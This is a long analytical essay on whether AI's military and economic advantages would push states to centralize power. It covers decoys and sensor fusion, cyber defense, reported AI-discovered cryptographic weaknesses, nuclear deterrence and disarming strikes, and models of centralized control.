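Burdette and colleagues at RAND argue that AI may help the side that hides rather than the side that searches. If AI could instead find everything on a battlefield, scattering launchers would do little to protect them. The RAND team recommends that the US military use AI for deception, mass, cyber resilience and mission command, in which local units decide how to carry out their orders.

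Armies find targets partly by sensor fusion, which combines radar, satellite images, radio signals and other data into one picture. An army trying to hide can use AI to plan against all of these together. According to ScienceBlog, RAND describes "fog of war machines" that would send fake radio traffic and move real troops while no satellite was overhead. They would also direct swarms of decoys, which can protect a tank that is still visible by making many other objects look like tanks.

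Suppose an army hides 100 real launchers among decoys, and the enemy's AI correctly recognizes 90 of them. The enemy then fires one missile at everything that its AI identifies as real:

| Decoys | Share of decoys the AI mistakes for real | Missiles fired at real launchers | Missiles fired at decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| 900 | 1% | 90 | 9 |
| 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 90 |

If better sensors make the AI a tenth as likely to mistake a decoy for a real target, the hider can still waste as many missiles by deploying ten times as many decoys, but this is worthwhile only if the decoys are cheap enough. At a 10% error rate, ten decoys waste one missile on average, so a decoy is worth using against a $1 million missile if it costs less than $100,000. At a 1% error rate, it has to cost less than $10,000.

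RAND also points out that sensor fusion is "NP-hard," which means that no known method can quickly solve every case. This is a weaker limit than it sounds, because it concerns the hardest cases. Finding the best delivery route is also NP-hard, but companies plan routes every day because a nearly perfect answer is good enough. An opponent can, however, create hard cases on purpose. Missing information is a more important limit, because even a superintelligent system can't analyze what its sensors didn't pick up.

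The idea of fog of war machines comes from Geist and Blumenthal's *Military Deception* (2019). In the version that War on the Rocks published, they suggest that an army could add signs of fakery to its real radio traffic so that the enemy would learn to ignore that traffic.

Other evidence suggests that the side searching for targets has the advantage over the side hiding them. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* says AI is better and much faster than people at finding objects in cluttered surroundings, although opponents can fool it. Ukraine's attacks on convoys also suggest that trucks are hard to hide when they must keep using the same roads. Deception can do little to protect an airfield or power station whose location everyone knows. RAND's argument is strongest for small, mobile forces such as missile launchers, which are often what a weaker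 country most needs to protect.

### Attacking and defending computers

Cyberattackers have a built-in advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. The RAND analysts think AI could weaken this advantage by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software.

A simple calculation shows why the number of flaws matters so much. If a program has n flaws and an attacker has a chance p of finding each one, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

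| Flaws in the software | Attacker finds each with a 2% chance | Attacker's AI raises this to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |

If AI made attackers five times as good at finding each flaw, defenders would have to remove about 81 of the 100 flaws just to keep the risk at 87%. Removing 99 would make them much safer than before. Defenders can also act first, since a company can test and fix its own code before release.

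However, people may use AI to write much more code. The GitHub developers in the earlier study wrote about 17 times as many lines with AI. If all of that code went into use, flaws per line would have to fall by 94% to keep the total number of flaws the same. Much of the world also runs on old software that nobody will rewrite soon. Attackers can also target the AI systems that defend a network, and ScienceBlog notes that an intruder who took over such a system could gain access to everything it protects.

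In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), another RAND publication, Michael Sulmeyer argues that most known cyber operations have had only limited effects, mainly because of a shortage of experts. AI could relieve that shortage, which is a reason to worry more about offense. If it does, the small damage from past cyberattacks is a poor guide to the damage from future ones.

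In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter predicting that AI would carry out more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones, within months. The signatories also wrote that defenders could use AI to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Attackers probably have the advantage until defenders fix those weaknesses, but defenders could have it afterward. A holdout's safety may therefore depend more on how fast it updates its software than on who controls its AI.

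### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). These findings may be the nearest thing yet to the kind of sudden breakthrough that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies told the US government first, and they are keeping their methods secret.

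They have not named the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relays a report that one widely used standard in online finance is still secure.

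A country that alone knew of such a weakness might read its rivals' messages or forge their digital signatures. But two companies found this one within months of each other. Both are American, which makes the example less reassuring for China, but they compete and don't normally share such research. They withheld the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the first was ahead.

The defense was also ready before the attack. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers had designed because they feared future quantum computers would break the old ones. The new standards rely on different mathematics, and Anthropic says the weaknesses do not affect them. A country that had already switched would have lost nothing, even without advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years earlier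 than intended.

This was partly luck, because cryptographers had prepared for a different threat. A replacement can also fail. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was not in use, so the attack put no working system at risk.

The result could have been much worse if an intelligence agency had made the discovery and told nobody. During the Second World War, Britain read many German messages for years because Germany kept trusting its Enigma machines. A government could also have stored encrypted messages to read later, and switching standards would not protect messages it had already copied. The advantage from a secret weakness lasts until the victim suspects something, finds the flaw, or happens to replace its systems.

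The discovery also gave the US government a reason to limit who could do such research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the National Security Agency asked the companies to pause this work and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

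### The size of the edge today

Nobody has measured how much stronger AI makes a whole army, but the drone figures allow a rough guess. Suppose drones do half of an army's damage to its enemy, AI guides half of those drones, and each guided drone is 3.5 times as effective as the others. The army then does about 1.6 times as much damage as it would without AI. That figure falls to 1.1 if guided drones are only 1.4 times as effective, the lowest of the earlier ratios, and rises to 2.75 if they are 8 times as effective, the highest.

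These are advantages over an army with no AI at all, and they do not account for countermeasures such as jamming-proof cables and better air defenses. Russia and Ukraine have fought for years with similar technology, and either side's advantage over the other is probably much smaller. A holdout that refused only centralized AI could still buy small chips, train small models and put them on drones.

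To remove even an edge of 1.6, a state should give up at most about 4.6% of what it would lose in defeat, using the earlier example's 2% risk of war each year for 25 years and m = 1. This limit assumes that centralizing is the only way to get the same strength.

More capable systems could quickly make this estimate obsolete. People still approve attacks in Ukraine, and CSIS found in early 2025 that no drones could yet coordinate and adapt as a true swarm. If one person could direct thousands of drones, the number of soldiers would no longer limit how many an army could use. Kakissis reports that Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

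Discoveries like the one in December could change the military advantage even faster, because they don't require factories or years of training. Their effect depends on whether the victim has a replacement ready. A flaw in the computers that control power stations could be much harder to fix than one in internet cryptography, because operators keep such equipment for decades and can rarely shut a station down to replace it.

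## What nuclear weapons do to a decisive lead

A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons may be able to survive without matching a stronger rival. If so, even a very large AI advantage would put much less pressure on it to centralize for defense. Aschenbrenner, though, expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrents as well. Nuclear weapons also provide the closest historical test of a decisive lead, because only one country had them for four years.

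### The American monopoly

In a talk at the Carnegie Council, the historian Michael Gordin dated the US atomic monopoly from August 1945 to August 1949 (Gordin, 2010). For most of that time, the United States had very few warheads. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey, lists 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

Using American atomic bombs would have been slow. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry them, and those bombers needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the teams together could prepare two a day, so readying the 50 bombs in the 1948 stockpile would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target. Half of the simulated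 bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from their targets.

The Soviet Union, meanwhile, could threaten Western Europe with its army. American intelligence estimated in 1948 that Soviet forces could overrun the continent in about six months. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* reports that a military committee concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country. American planners expected their forces to retreat, bomb the Soviet Union from Britain, and then fight their way back into Europe much as they had in 1944.

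The American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more cautious, but it did not make him give up eastern Europe. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, dropped his demands for control of the Turkish Straits, and accepted Truman's refusal to give him an occupation zone in Japan. But he tightened his hold on eastern Europe, where Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Holloway finds that the bomb also made Stalin less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would invite more pressure.

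Berlin shows both effects. In June 1948, Stalin cut the land routes to the city's western sectors to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although these planes could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for almost eleven months, but he never seriously interfered with the airlift that defeated it, and his officers kept helping to manage the air routes into Berlin. He lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having prevented the creation of West Germany.

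Avey attributes part of this restraint to the American monopoly, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a possible American nuclear response during the crisis. The Soviet Union had just lost about 27 million people and might have avoided another world war anyway.

The United States had several reasons not to use its advantage to disarm the Soviet Union. Its arsenal was too small to win quickly, and its European allies would have suffered the consequences of an attempt. Truman did not want to use the bomb again, and American leaders doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack. They also thought they had more time. Experts had expected a Soviet bomb around 1952, according to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago*, but the Soviets first tested one on August 29, 1949.

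About 70% of the warheads in the American arsenal in 1949 were less than a year old, so the US nuclear monopoly ended just as it was becoming militarily useful. By 1953, the United States had more than 1,000 warheads. Stalin reportedly said that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or so later, the Americans might have tested theirs on his country.

These four years show that a country can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon and still be unable or unwilling to dictate to its main rival. They are a weaker guide to an AI leader with better weapons of every kind and robots to build them quickly, because the American lead was in one weapon and the Soviet army could offset much of it.

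### Surviving without catching up

Once both sides had large nuclear arsenals, safety came to depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained that a stronger state might win every conventional battle and still be unable to protect its cities. The outcome of a dispute between nuclear states therefore depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run more risk.

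In the threshold inequality, nuclear deterrence mainly lowers the chance that a rival will test its edge in war. In the earlier case, with an edge of 2 and m at 4, a 2% yearly risk of war could justify giving up about 18% of what the holdout would lose in defeat. If fear of retaliation cut that risk to 0.1% a year, the limit would fall to about 1.1%. But a war between nuclear states could also be far more destructive. If it were ten times as bad for the holdout as a conventional defeat, the limit would rise to about 11% of the original loss, and deterrence would have removed less than half of the pressure on the holdout.

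To escape this limit, an attacker has to destroy the weapons before the other side can launch them, stop the order to launch, or shoot down whatever is launched.

### How hard a disarming strike is

If a state keeps 100 warheads in 100 separate places, and an attacker has an independent chance p of destroying each one, the attacker's chance of destroying them all is p^100.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble would pay. If π is the chance of complete success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack itself, the prize must be worth more than

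(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Ignoring I, which is small by comparison, gives these results:

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive | Smallest prize worth the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 170 times the damage from retaliation |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 1.7 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 times |

At 99%, an attacker would still fail almost two times in three. But the protection disappears quickly once the attacker gets very close to perfection (last row). The formula also assumes that doing nothing is safe. A leader who expected the rival to strike first, or to gain a decisive lead in AI, might accept much worse odds.

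Treating each warhead's survival as independent can make an arsenal look safer than it is, because warheads often share a launcher. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200. If the same 100 warheads were on five submarines, an attacker with a 95% chance of sinking each submarine would have a 77% chance of destroying the whole arsenal, compared with 0.6% if each warhead had to be destroyed independently. Britain relies entirely on submarines and usually has only one on patrol, so its safety depends on how likely an attacker is to find that submarine.

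A shared failure can have an even larger effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cyberattack on the command network prevents every launch. An attacker that would otherwise have a 0.6% chance of complete success would then have about a 10.5% chance, without any better weapons. A single flaw in widely used software or cryptography could cause such a failure.

Shared errors can also protect the defender. An attacker may calculate a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead but have missed a decoy or a new hiding place. If there is a one-in-five chance that such a mistake has cut the true figure to 95%, the chance of destroying every warhead falls from 90% to about 73%. The attacker can't rehearse the whole operation against the real targets, so some doubt will always remain.

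Experts disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Some argue that losing even a few cities would make any victory meaningless. Others argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so destroying most of an enemy's arsenal is worthwhile. This second view has long influenced US policy, and a leader who accepted it might find a partly successful strike tempting in an extreme crisis.

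### How AI might help the attacker

Disarming strikes were becoming easier before AI was a major concern. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that states have protected their arsenals mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by hiding them. According to a summary of their argument from King's College London, more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective, and better remote sensing has done the same to hiding.

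Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, sound bends and scatters, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects improved sensors and analysis to find even the quietest submarines now in service. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect surface wakes, then send underwater drones to follow any submarines it found.

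In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) also points to satellites that scan with lasers, which he says can detect submarines as deep as 200 meters. That depth looks optimistic, since the aircraft lasers that map the seabed usually reach only tens of meters. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

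A defender can play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, jam sensors, or keep its submarines in guarded waters near home. But new submarines take a long time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. If AI sped up research enough, an attacker could find a weakness long before the defender could replace its fleet.

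Mobile missile launchers, which Russia and China carry on large trucks, are easier to see. AI could sort through satellite images and intercepted signals to shrink the area an attacker has to search. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that a launcher can move after it is found and before a weapon arrives. A truck driving at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometers after 30 minutes, but only about 310 after 10 minutes. Faster missiles therefore help an attacker a great deal, and a missile that could receive new directions in flight would help even more. The defender can respond with cheap measures such as netting over roads, tunnels and dummy trucks, or by blinding satellites in a crisis.

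Missile defense would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect strike. Suppose a first strike had a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, and defenses had a 90% chance of stopping each one that survived. Each warhead would then have a 0.5% chance of getting through. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of stopping all 100 would be 61%, compared with 0.6% without defenses. Such a defense would be hard to build. Winter-Levy cites a possible US system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

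Pimpale argues that AI could change this by making weapons cheaper. In his example, a $10 million interceptor is a poor defense against a $1 million missile, but a $100,000 interceptor would be a good one. That would require a hundredfold fall in cost, but he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and a defense often needs several interceptors per missile. The retaliating state can also add cheap decoys, fire many missiles at once, or avoid missile defenses with weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing.

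Command systems may be the weakest point, because an attacker wouldn't have to find every weapon. AI-assisted hacking could delay an order to retaliate or make leaders doubt their warning systems. States have prepared by using many separate networks and building command bunkers, some of them 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead. With backups like these, a state could still retaliate after an attack cut off or killed its leaders.

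### Whether countermeasures can keep up

Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who helped develop the idea of fog of war machines, thinks computers will not make nuclear forces transparent. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains two of his reasons. First, sensor data may be false, and no amount of further data can settle which data to trust. Second, sensor fusion is computationally difficult.

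An approximate answer avoids that difficulty for most military purposes, but a disarming strike allows unusually little error. A search that finds 95 of 100 launchers would be excellent in an ordinary war, but here the five it missed could be catastrophic. The defender also has an advantage that doesn't depend on computing theory, since it can test countermeasures on its own weapons while the attacker has to guess how those weapons behave.

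Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect deterrence to survive, mainly because the defender has so many cheap responses. They worry most that AI might improve faster than states can adapt. Building thousands of satellites or interceptors would take years and give rivals plenty of warning. But a rival might not notice a sudden improvement in how a state analyzes data it already collects, and so might not know that its own submarines needed better protection. The United States had a milder advantage of this sort for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, when it could often track Soviet submarines as they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

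Even then, a leader would have to trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. American restraint in the 1940s suggests many would refuse. Pimpale thinks this reluctance could weaken, because very accurate weapons could destroy silos with small explosions and little fallout. He estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions.

A country can respond to a better-armed rival by building more warheads. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press wrote that China had about 350 deliverable warheads that year and that they expected the number to double within a few years. If each warhead were a separate target that an attacker could destroy with 99% probability, doubling the number would cut the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 3% to about 0.1%.

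Other responses are more dangerous. A state that doubts its arsenal would survive may plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Horowitz expects such states to take more risks with AI too, for example by letting it judge whether an attack is under way. In 1983, a Soviet computer system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated the report as a malfunction. An AI warning system would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, and a future officer might trust it too much to question it. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a disarming strike possible.

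### States without nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. About 30 others, including most NATO members, Japan and South Korea, rely on an ally's. The remaining 150 or so countries have no nuclear deterrent to offset a rival's AI advantage, although most benefit from the norm against conquest and many have no likely attacker.

A country can rely less on an ally's nuclear weapons than on its own, because the ally would have to risk its own cities to defend it. The think tank Defense Priorities describes a worry that this protection is becoming less reliable as weapons get better at hitting nuclear forces. An American president with only a handful of surviving missiles might use them to retaliate for an attack on the United States, but might not risk using them to defend Estonia.

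A country could also build its own bomb instead of trying to keep up in AI. North Korea built one with a tiny economy and very little advanced technology. But a nuclear program takes years, and rivals may attack before it succeeds. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

In the 1940s, the Soviet Union also had the protection of an army that could seize Western Europe, which its rival valued. Few countries today could threaten anything on that scale, but some could seriously damage a neighbor or a shipping route.

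### Pressure that deterrence does not stop

Nuclear weapons protect a state best when its survival is at stake. They did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, or Ukraine from occupying part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. A rival with better AI could likewise steal secrets, win disputes over distant territory or help a nuclear state's enemies without provoking a nuclear response.

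Coercion is harder when the demand is more serious. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has made the weaker state give way on what it cares about most.

An AI leader that also had the stronger nuclear arsenal might do better, but the evidence on nuclear threats is mixed. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded a change in another state's behavior, and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. In the same journal issue, Matthew Kroenig found that the side with more nuclear weapons tended to win nuclear crises. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that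 both sides of this debate have drawn unwarranted conclusions, because most studies don't properly account for how states choose when to make threats. For example, the data omit a stronger state's greatest successes, when a weaker rival gives in before any threat is made.

Deterrence offers little protection against economic decline. A nuclear state can't credibly threaten to destroy a city over customers lost to foreign companies or a rival's refusal to sell it chips. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, and no foreign army had invaded, but its economy had stagnated for years and its republics wanted independence. A nuclear state that chose not to centralize its AI could be safe from conquest yet fall so far behind economically that its government is at risk.

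## Whether AI's advantage depends on centralizing power

Most estimates of AI's advantage compare using AI with not using it, but a group that refuses to centralize power can still use AI. The pressure on that group to centralize depends on how much strength it gives up by keeping power dispersed.

### What centralizing adds

In the earlier example, centralized AI doubled a state's strength and dispersed AI multiplied it by 1.8, so the edge from centralizing was a factor of about 1.11. With m at 2, a holdout with dispersed AI that started level with its centralized rival would win about 45% of the time instead of 50%. Without AI, it would win only 20% of the time, so dispersed AI recovers more than four fifths of the lost chance of winning.

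The table below keeps centralized AI at 2 and varies what dispersed AI can do. The last column uses the earlier 40% chance of war over 25 years and gives the largest sacrifice worth making to centralize, as a share of what the holdout would lose in defeat.

| Dispersed AI multiplies strength by | Edge from centralizing | Holdout's chance of winning | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
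| 1 (no gain) | 2.00 | 20% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 1.67 | 26% | 9.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 36% | 5.6% |
| 1.8 | 1.11 | 45% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| 2.2 | 0.91 | 55% | Centralizing makes the state weaker |

The pressure to centralize does not necessarily grow as AI improves. If centralized AI made a state 20 times as strong and dispersed AI made it 18 times as strong, the centralized state would still be 1.11 times as strong as the dispersed one. That ratio would grow if centralizing also made a state improve faster. If two states started equally strong and one became 10% stronger each year while the other became 9% stronger, the first would be 1.26 times as strong as the second after 25 years.

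Nobody has measured this ratio for AI, and 1.8 is only an illustration. The available arguments and evidence mostly concern whether centralizing helps at all, and the answer may differ for an army, an economy and a society.

### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this objection in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and it can process far more of that data than any person could.

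Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. Each puts effort into the business, and they later split the proceeds in a way that depends on who owns what. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes a manager's effort λ times as valuable. But a manager who owns a café could earn something from it without headquarters, and so has more reason to work hard. The share of the effort's value that the manager could get alone is α. Central ownership is certain to be better when

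λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from how the parties split the proceeds. Each receives its average contribution over every order in which the three could join the business. In half of those orders, a manager joins before headquarters, so only what the manager could do alone counts. In a sixth of them, the manager joins right after headquarters and before the other manager, which is when coordination matters. What the manager could do alone therefore gets three times as much weight as coordination.

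If λ is 1.5 and α is 0.1, central ownership wins, because 1.5 is more than 1.3. This assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If only a café's manager can know what the neighborhood likes, headquarters can do nothing with the café without that manager, and local ownership always wins in the model. AI changes this result by making that knowledge transferable.

Headquarters also has to keep track of everything it owns. If there are N cafés and it can follow only K of them, the condition becomes

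λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

If α is 0.1 and headquarters can follow only 10 of 100 cafés, central ownership is certain to be better once coordination makes effort about 11 times as valuable. That threshold falls to 2.2 times if headquarters can follow 50 cafés, and to 1.1 times if it can follow all 100. Better AI could therefore make central ownership worthwhile by letting headquarters follow more cafés, even if nothing about the cafés changed.

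This version overstates the importance of processing power because it compares owning every café with owning none, while a real headquarters could take over just the ten it can follow. Central ownership can also be better when neither condition holds, for example if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers'. Even when a condition holds, it doesn't show how much a chain gains by centralizing, and a 1% gain would put far less pressure on rivals than a doubling of output.

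Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. American retailing has moved in all three directions. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

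In retailing, then, competition favored centralized firms, although the change took decades and many small shops survived. Nearly all of this evidence predates modern AI, and other advantages of size, such as buying in bulk, probably explain part of the change. Across the wider economy, firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, mostly in sales rather than staff. But this may be because successful firms had more money to spend on technology.

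This evidence is about economic control, mainly within single firms. Walmart could centralize its own stores while still competing with Target and Amazon, so a country could get the same efficiency without putting one firm or ministry in charge of all its shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends less on centralization itself than on whether people can hold those in charge accountable.

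They also give reasons to keep some decisions local. AI handles common situations better than rare ones. Signals take time and can fail, so a drone with milliseconds to react can't wait for headquarters. Local decisions may also work better during turbulence and innovation, and most wars are turbulent. Finally, AI can spread knowledge to local units as well as gather it at the center, so a platoon or small firm with a copy of a good model could know much of what only headquarters used to know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this but expect centralization to keep its advantage where units depend heavily on each other.

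### One AI for a whole economy

Differences in people's goals, as well as knowledge, limit an organization's size. These differences lead people in large organizations to spend time bargaining, monitoring each other and protecting their positions. This work grows faster than headcount, partly because the number of relationships does. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that AGI could remove most of these costs. If every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's goals, nobody would need to watch for shirking or hidden motives, and the company could grow far beyond today's limits. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy. Some countries might therefore nationalize everything, put one AGI in charge, and outcompete countries that refused. That AGI might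 serve a supreme leader or a small group, so centralizing the economy could also centralize political power.

Dai doesn't estimate how large this advantage would be. Suppose conflicting goals make an economy produce a fifth less than it could. A centralized economy that eliminated this loss would produce 1.25 times as much as an economy that eliminated none of it. But AI could also help separate firms write contracts, check quality and settle disputes. If that eliminated half of the loss, the centralized economy would produce only 1.11 times as much.

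Dai had earlier suggested that different AGIs might coordinate easily, perhaps by merging their goals into a compromise they would all pursue. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* presents single control as another way to make coordination easier. But if separate AGIs could coordinate easily, the argument for single control would be weaker, because thousands of owners could get many of the benefits of a single organization while each kept some influence over the shared goals.

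Shared goals also don't give every copy the same information. A copy that runs a port and a copy that runs a hospital would see different things, and copies would still have to decide what to pass on and whom to believe. Hayek's problem of how to use dispersed knowledge would therefore remain even if no copy were selfish. The economy would also be more fragile, since a flaw in the one AGI could affect every factory at once.

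People have overestimated central control before. In 1961, Paul Samuelson's leading economics textbook suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one as early as 1984. An AGI would be a far better planner than Soviet officials were, so their failure doesn't refute Dai's argument. But their failure is a reason for a government to want evidence from real organizations before it puts its whole economy under one system.

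### When rulers need fewer people

With AI, rulers might also no longer need soldiers and workers to cooperate, because robots could fight and work as their owners direct. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralization could reduce people's bargaining power and their reasons to invest in education, which could weaken democracy.

This argument explains why concentrating political power over society would become easier, but it doesn't show that foreign rivals would force anyone to do it. Suppose repression used to make a state 30% weaker because people worked and fought badly for a government they hated. If robots eliminated this weakness, the repressive state would be as strong as a free state with the same robots, and competition would favor neither freedom nor repression.

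Competition would begin to favor repression if supporting citizens became a burden. Suppose two countries produce the same amount, but one leaves 60% of its output to its people and the other leaves them 20%. The second would have twice as much to spend on weapons and investment, a large advantage gained directly by ignoring what its citizens want.

However, the same AI that made workers unnecessary would probably make countries much richer. If both economies became ten times as large and people kept their old living standards, the first country would spend 6% of its output on its people and the second 2%. The second country's edge in remaining output would shrink from a factor of 2 to 1.04. Citizens would expect to share in the new wealth, but a free country could leave them several times better off and still keep most of its output for other purposes. Free countries can also cut consumption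 in an emergency, as Britain did when it devoted about half its national income to the Second World War while Parliament kept sitting.

### Headquarters and the front line

In the best-known recent analysis of military command, a 2026 study of AI and future warfare, Burdette and colleagues at RAND expect a mixture of centralized and decentralized command. They don't expect AI to lead armies to put one brilliant machine in charge or to let swarms decide everything for themselves. As ScienceBlog explains their reasoning, mission command survives because commanders are limited mainly by information rather than brainpower. Front-line units know things that headquarters doesn't, and headquarters knows things that they don't. AI makes both more capable but doesn't give them the same information.

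A simple example shows why a mixture can beat either extreme. Suppose headquarters makes the right choice 90% of the time, but jamming lets only 60% of its orders through. A local unit makes the right choice 75% of the time:

| Who decides | Share of cases in which the unit does the right thing |
|---|---|
| Headquarters only | 54% |
| Local unit only | 75% |
| Headquarters when its order arrives, otherwise the local unit | 84% |

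With perfect communications, headquarters alone would do best in this example. Better networks could therefore make central command more attractive, but an enemy has a strong incentive to jam them, as both sides do in Ukraine.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published by the US Army War College, notes that mission command depends on very well prepared units. A holdout that gives local units more authority without training them might get fast but bad decisions. AI advice could make up for some missing experience, as long as the software works without a connection.

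The RAND finding applies only to command within an army, and it gives little reassurance about political power, because an army can delegate many decisions and still serve one ruler. In the past, delegation was politically risky because an officer with freedom to act could also join a coup. A ruler can let a drone that pursues his goals choose its route and timing without sharing power with anyone. *Fighting with Data* (2026), from the US Army War College Press, argues that AI-enabled mission command spreads thinking across a network of people and machines. Such a network disperses human power only to the extent that people still make the decisions.

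China's military must weigh the same benefits against that political risk. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command*, summarize a separate RAND study of Chinese military writings. Some Chinese military researchers want mission command because future wars will move too fast and produce too much data for senior commanders to handle. But Beijing strongly prefers central command, which helps the Communist Party keep political control of the armed forces.

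The study describes three possible futures. Beijing could trust its officers and delegate fully. It could endorse delegation while mid-level commanders resisted it, in which case some units would perform well and others would exceed their authority. Or it could keep central command and accept slower, less flexible decisions. The RAND team expects adoption to be uneven and incomplete. *China’s Military May Discard Its Rigid Command Structure*, published by NGAUS, an association of US National Guard officers, quotes the study as predicting "quicker decision-making, better adaptability, and greater resilience" if China did adopt mission command fully.

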